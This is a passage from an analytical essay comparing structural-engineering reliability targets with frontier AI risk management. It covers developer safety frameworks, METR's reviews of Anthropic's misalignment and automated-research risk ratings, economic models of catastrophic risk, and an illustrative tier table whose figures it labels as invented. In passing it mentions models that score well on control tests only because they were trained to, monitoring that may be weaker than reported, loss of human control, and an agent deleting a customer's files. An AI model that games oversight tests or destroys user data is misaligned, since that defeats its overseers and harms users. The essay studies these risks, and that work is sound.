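These frameworks openly consider **cost**. Google DeepMind says its safeguards should balance safety with innovation. It recommends no more than security level 2+ for cyber-capable models, partly because defenders can adapt and partly because higher security would slow innovation. It accepts substantial costs at the level where AI fully automates AI research. Anthropic explains in each risk report whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Neither company states the price of a safeguard or a sum per life saved.

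Both companies also consider what competitors do. If another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. Anthropic may make a similar argument, but if that argument is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must all approve the report. Structural codes have no similar provision, so the designer of a grandstand can't justify thinner columns by pointing to weak ones in a nearby stadium.

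**Independent checking** increases with the tier only in some cases. Google DeepMind adds the safety case at a critical level, but an internal governance body reviews it, and outside experts take part when the company thinks it appropriate. OpenAI said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra. Under the EU code, signatories must normally use outside evaluators at every tier, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

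Anthropic requires a full outside review when a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals involved must have no close personal ties to its staff. These requirements resemble Denmark's definition of a third party for its highest structural class. Anthropic also aims to get outside reviews when they are not required, and calls the practice an experiment.

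### Why developers grade capabilities instead of probabilities

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a more direct approach in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold would state how much risk is too much. In one example, a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing X amount of damage by more than Y percentage points, with X and Y left unspecified. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set the acceptable level of risk.

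Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines each critical level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to follow one. Its tests then measure those abilities. This is similar to how code committees derive partial factors from a target β, except that DeepMind has no numerical target. The company says its assessments will often involve subjective analysis because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing.

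Anthropic once had something like a partial factor, a sixfold buffer between a current model and the next threshold. It dropped the figure in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine the buffer's size. At the same time it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, which could miss new risks or be too strict. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds slightly below each critical level so that a model does not pass the level between two assessments, but it gives no general size for this margin.

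### Can outsiders check a "low" rating?

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also took a worse view of the risk from known kinds of weapons, after disclosing that for eleven months it had missed a gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. It kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was less confident in it, because models had become so good at the best tests that the results were no longer very informative.

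Outside reviewers have questioned the reasoning behind the ratings more than the ratings themselves. In May, METR (2026) found that the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the level of risk. In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the training.

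The three reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was also fairly light, relying only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

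METR had much more access in its next assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even with more access, much of the confidential material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

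Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies' claims about risk is premature. There is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control, and a model may do well on the tests for this only because it was trained to. Companies also do not yet make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. In structural design, by contrast, a checker can recompute the reliability index β from the stated distributions and get the same answer, even if the distributions are wrong.

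## Does the cost-optimal argument hold for catastrophic AI harms?

Even if outsiders could check a developer's risk estimate, someone would still have to decide how small the risk should be. For structures, designers can keep adding material until one more unit costs as much as the losses it prevents. The best yearly failure probability is then P = aC₁/(nC_f), where C_f is the cost of a failure. This method assumes that the harm has a limit, society rebuilds after a failure, and engineers know roughly how fast extra material lowers the risk. These assumptions are reasonable for a roof but doubtful for the worst AI harms, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of human control over AI.

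### Very large harms

The size of a harm alone does not make the formula invalid. The optimal probability of failure is inversely proportional to the harm, so it reaches zero only if the harm is infinite. If safety spending cuts risk exponentially, each tenfold increase in harm adds the same amount to optimal spending. For the structure whose failure cost three times its construction, a failure a million times costlier would justify spending only about 10 percent more on construction.

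That is cheap because steel reduces the risk so effectively. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the same exponential curve to AI but assumes that safeguards are much less effective. His baseline is a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone, realised after about ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If each American life is valued at $10 million, the optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of roughly 0.3 percent.

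In Jones's model, spending grows only with the logarithm of the harm, but each halving of the removable risk costs a year's GDP. Tripling the value at stake means cutting that risk to a third, which takes about 1.6 more halvings, or another 16 percent of GDP a year for ten years. Jones's own spending figure rises by slightly less, from 15.8 to 29.5 percent, when he counts one future generation, because each further sacrifice of income hurts more.

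Risk may not fall exponentially with spending on safeguards. If doubling total spending halved the risk, so that P = a/X, the optimal spending would grow with the square root of the harm. A harm 100 times greater would justify 10 times the spending.

In Jones's 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies far more spending on catastrophic risks than governments now do. They think this argument should guide democratic governments, because arguments from the value of all future people would demand extreme sacrifices from those alive today.

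### Harm with no known limit

If disasters ten times worse are a hundred times rarer, the larger disasters add little to the average loss. But if they are only ten times rarer, each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount to the average, which grows without limit. Economists call both patterns fat-tailed because the probability falls by the same factor at each tenfold step, whereas under a bell curve it falls by a larger factor each time.

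In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) showed that fat tails can arise from ignorance alone. Someone with limited data must estimate the spread of outcomes, and the uncertainty in that estimate makes extremes more likely than a bell curve would suggest. As outcomes become more extreme, their probability then falls more slowly than the damage to welfare rises, so the expected value of protection has no limit. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

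The theorem does not apply where strong prior knowledge limits the total damage. Structures meet that condition, since a collapsing hall cannot kill more people than are in and around it. In 2009, Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among a handful of dangers whose worst cases might be comparable to climate change, though he thought climate change was much more critical.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman added a parameter, λ, for the value of avoiding the end of civilisation. It works like the value of a statistical life, measured in multiples of a person's yearly consumption. With the degree of risk aversion he uses, his equations reduce to a short formula for the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability q of catastrophe:

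share = qλ / (1 + qλ)

If q is 0.5 percent, the share is 33 percent when λ is 100, roughly the usual value for one person's life. It rises to 83 percent when λ is 1,000 and 98 percent when λ is 10,000. Nobody knows which λ is right for a civilisation, so the result depends mostly on the value the analyst assumes.

Critics disputed the premise that losses can grow without bound. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, pointed out that under Weitzman's assumptions society would pay 10 trillion dollars to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a strike, even 1 in 10^1,000,000. When Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, capped the value of an extra unit of consumption, the expected benefit of protection became finite, and a thin-tailed distribution sometimes justified more spending than a fat-tailed one.

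The cap makes the result finite, but the result still depends heavily on where the cap is set. Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, describe a study in which the optimal spending to eliminate warming was 10 percent of consumption if a disaster could, at worst, cut consumption to 0.5 percent of today's level, and 99 percent if it could cut consumption to a ten-millionth of today's level. Any such limit lies far outside experience.

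Pindyck also objects to valuing catastrophes one at a time. If there were twelve, each worth 10 percent of GDP to prevent, the total would be 120 percent of GDP. Jones replies in effect that the other existential risks are small enough to leave his figures nearly unchanged, which is plausible only if AI is the largest risk. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concluded that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies. For AI, it seems usable for harms with a defensible upper limit and unreliable for the rest.

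### The risk that money cannot remove

Even a finite harm causes trouble if some of the risk stays whatever anyone spends. Add a floor P₀ to the probability:

P = P₀ + exp(−X/a)

As with gross errors in structures, the best X does not change as the harm grows, but the cost of the floor, nC_f·P₀, rises in proportion to the harm. Once the harm is large enough, that cost exceeds the system's benefits, and it is better not to build the system.

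In Jones's model, even unlimited spending cannot reduce the risk below 0.5 percent, and after a decade of spending 15.8 percent of GDP it is still 0.67 percent. Jones assumes that AI will be developed, so this floor does not affect his answer, but it matters a great deal to the earlier question of whether to develop AI.

His own figures give a rough answer to that question. He values an average American's remaining 40 years at about 180 times yearly consumption, so a year of life is worth 4.5 years' consumption. Under his assumption about how fast extra income loses its value, a year at double the income is worth 5.0, and no income, however large, makes a year worth more than 5.5. A person offered double the income should therefore accept at most a 10 percent risk of death, and a person offered unlimited riches at most 18 percent. If AI also doubled the remaining years of life, the second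 limit would rise to 59 percent. (These figures ignore discounting and count only people now alive.)

They fit Jones's 2024 study of the same choice. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), explosive growth outweighs the existential risk in that study only if each doubling of income adds nearly as much to people's welfare as the one before, or if people expect to live much longer. A floor of 0.5 percent would pass such a test easily and a floor of 20 percent would often fail it, so the decision depends on a number nobody can measure.

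Nordhaus makes a related point about asteroids. If no policy can prevent the very worst strikes, they don't affect the choice between policies. Society can prevent the worst AI outcomes by declining to build the system, so those outcomes do affect the choice. A single company cannot make that decision for everyone, so many developers judge only marginal risk, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines as the difference from a chosen baseline. When three companies have equally capable models, each can truthfully say that its own adds little to the risk from the other two, and none of them counts the combined risk from all three.

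### One attempt only

The JCSS bases its targets on the assumption that owners systematically rebuild or repair after a failure. Köhler explains that the decision recurs more than the physical structure does, because society keeps facing similar choices and applies the same rule each time. The loss from one failure is then the cost of rebuilding plus the other harm, and averages make sense because many more cases will follow.

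After a catastrophe that ends the series, the loss is everything that would have followed. Let v be the yearly benefit that would stop, and let it stay constant. At interest rate r, a stream of v a year is worth v/r today, and a small yearly chance P of losing it costs about vP/r². The best probability becomes

P = aC₁r²/v

The acceptable probability is now proportional to the square of the interest rate, so raising the rate from 2 to 5 percent multiplies the acceptable probability by 6.25. In the structural formula, the same change multiplies it by only 1.75 for a 50-year life. Rackwitz's rule keeps the public interest rate below economic growth, so if benefits grew with the economy, their present value would be infinite, and so would the loss. The rule does not cause this problem for buildings because the loss there is the price of a new building and the harm of one collapse.

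The Life Quality Index also fails for large changes. It values small reductions in the death rate of a population that continues to exist. With the Dutch figures used for the office beam, its small-change formula values cutting everyone's yearly risk of death by one percentage point at 110 percent of income, which nobody can pay. Calculating directly from the index gives 65 percent. Neither figure accounts for people who would never be born.

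Conte and Kelly report several climate-economics models in which governments learn from rising temperatures over decades and adjust in time. AI could leave much less time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. Gan uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that this period would last a year and a half at full speed.

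### No record to calibrate against

Code committees could base their reliability targets on existing buildings because there were millions of them and few had collapsed. AI developers have only a few years of experience, with systems that change every few months. A short record is an especially poor guide to fat-tailed losses. Conte and Kelly fitted a normal distribution to the damage from American hurricanes. Under that distribution, only 1 percent of storms would cause more than 31.1 billion dollars in damage, but three of the last 71 storms, about 4 percent, had exceeded that amount.

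Running many copies of a model adds little to the record. If 10,000 halls each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of collapse per year, about one falls each year, and engineers can look for the same fault in the rest. If 10,000 copies of one model share a hidden flaw with a 1 in 10,000 chance of showing up in a year, nothing happens in most years, and then all the copies may fail together. The average loss is the same, but there is no early failure to learn from. Conte and Kelly describe a similar problem for insurers, who cannot spread their risk when one disaster causes damage in many places. Attackers can also target the weakest safeguard, whereas snow does not fall more heavily on weaker roofs.

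The cost curve of safeguards is the largest gap. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. An engineer who misjudges the distributions for Köhler's bar may get the slope *a* wrong by a factor of two. The same error is much worse when a system must reach a very small probability of failure and nobody can test the result. If *a* is twice as large as assumed, a developer who spends what should be enough to reach 1 in a million reaches only 1 in 1,000.

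Gan shows how this ignorance affects a limit on risk. The model caps the monthly chance of catastrophe at about 1 percent, and it limits the delay in development to 12 months so that a rival cannot overtake. Without any safety research, the final system's risk would be 57 times the cap. Meeting the cap takes 5.8 halvings of the hazard, and each halving takes 2.9 months at the assumed productivity of safety research, even with all computing power devoted to safety. If the true productivity is less than 57 percent of that assumption, no policy can satisfy both limits. Gan based the assumed value on the AI Futures Project's judgements because no measurement was available.

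### An illustrative set of tiers

Grading safeguards by harm could still work below the catastrophic level, and there is some demand for it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) warns that without common minimum thresholds, companies may race to the bottom on safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Most of the 166 experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, but it remained unclear which thresholds would be appropriate.

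The table below applies the structural formula to AI, with these assumptions:

- Safeguards cost money every year, and a fixed yearly sum divides the chance of an incident by ten. That sum is 1 million dollars where safety is cheap and 100 million where it is expensive. Both figures are invented.
- The best yearly chance is that sum divided by 2.3 and then by the harm.
- A floor of 1 in 10,000 a year, also invented, remains whatever the developer spends. The best chances are in addition to it.
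- Tier 2 starts from California's threshold of 1 billion dollars in damage, and tier 3 is near OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from one incident | $10 million | $1 billion | $100 billion | No known limit, or irreversible |
| Best yearly chance, cheap safety | 1 in 23 | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 230,000 | Cannot be filled |
| Best yearly chance, expensive safety | Safeguards not worth buying | 1 in 23 | 1 in 2,300 | Cannot be filled |
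| Average yearly loss from the floor | $1,000 | $100,000 | $10 million | Cannot be filled |
| Incident-free system-years needed to confirm the cheap-safety target | 70 | 6,900 | 690,000 | Cannot be filled |
| Who checks | A colleague | A separate team | A third party with no financial ties | A third party and a public authority |
| Method | Fixed rules | Target probability | Risk assessment, scenario by scenario | Decision whether to build |

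The checking and method rows are choices, so a regulator could fill them in now. They follow the Danish checking rules and ISO's three levels of decision, with a further step at the top.

Companies could replace the invented figures in tier 1 with real ones. Small incidents, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, happen often enough for a company to measure how much a safeguard reduces them, and it can also measure what the safeguard costs. Rough figures would be enough. A tier 2 company with low safety costs would lose about 3 million dollars a year on average if its probability were ten times the cost-optimal one, and 600,000 dollars if it were a tenth.

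Tier 2 is harder because of the number of system-years it requires. To be 95 percent confident that a yearly chance is below 1 in 2,300, a company needs about 6,900 independent years of operation without an incident. It could run 6,900 copies for a year, but if a flaw in the model would affect all of them, the result is closer to one observation than to 6,900. Because of the floor, even a fully accurate record could never confirm a target stricter than 1 in 10,000, such as the cheap-safety target in tier 3. For that target, a company would have to estimate the probability of each link in a chain, from a theft of the model to a successful attack, much as engineers do for a gas explosion. In tier 3, the floor adds an average loss of 10 million dollars a year, over twenty times the average loss from the removable risk that remains after the best cheap safeguards. Whether to deploy the system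 therefore matters more than how many safeguards to add.

Tier 4 has no value for harm, so its cost-optimal probability cannot be calculated. An aviation-style number would not help. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites the American rule that failures preventing a safe landing should occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. Evidence can support that number because airliners fly similar routes many times and engineers can test their parts separately.

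The period over which to set the target is also uncertain. A yearly probability suits what Gan calls state hazard, the danger of having a system of a given ability in use, which accumulates over time. Step hazard, the danger of creating a more capable system, depends on how far development advances, not how long it takes. Slowing development therefore adds months of state hazard without reducing step hazard, unless developers use the extra time for safety research. Tiers for new models would need a limit per advance as well as a limit per year.

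The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives a numerical example of a tier 4 target, a rule that each company must incur less than 1 percent existential risk per month, enforced by third-party assessors. The group thinks this type of rule is probably ideal, though difficult to carry out well. A company at that limit for a year would have an 11 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and with five companies at the limit, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe would be 45 percent. The target is a compromise with the speed of development, not the result of a cost calculation, and is set against an example in which the risk at full speed is 75 percent.

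In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) suggests getting the probabilities from AI forecasting models run by an outside body. The models would read each company's code and research notes and estimate the chance of specific disasters over 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. Numerical estimates over stated periods would be a clear improvement on words such as "low". Regulators could score the forecasts on events that happen often, but good scores there would be weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate for disasters that have never happened.

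Gan simulates what a ceiling might achieve if safety research is productive enough. The developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path with every milestone delayed by the length of that first phase. Because its total computing power keeps growing, the path takes up a smaller share than it would have without the delay, and the rest goes to safety research. At the lowest research productivity for which this plan works, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. Gan does not convert one result into the other, which leaves the public to decide whether 8 percent is low enough to build.
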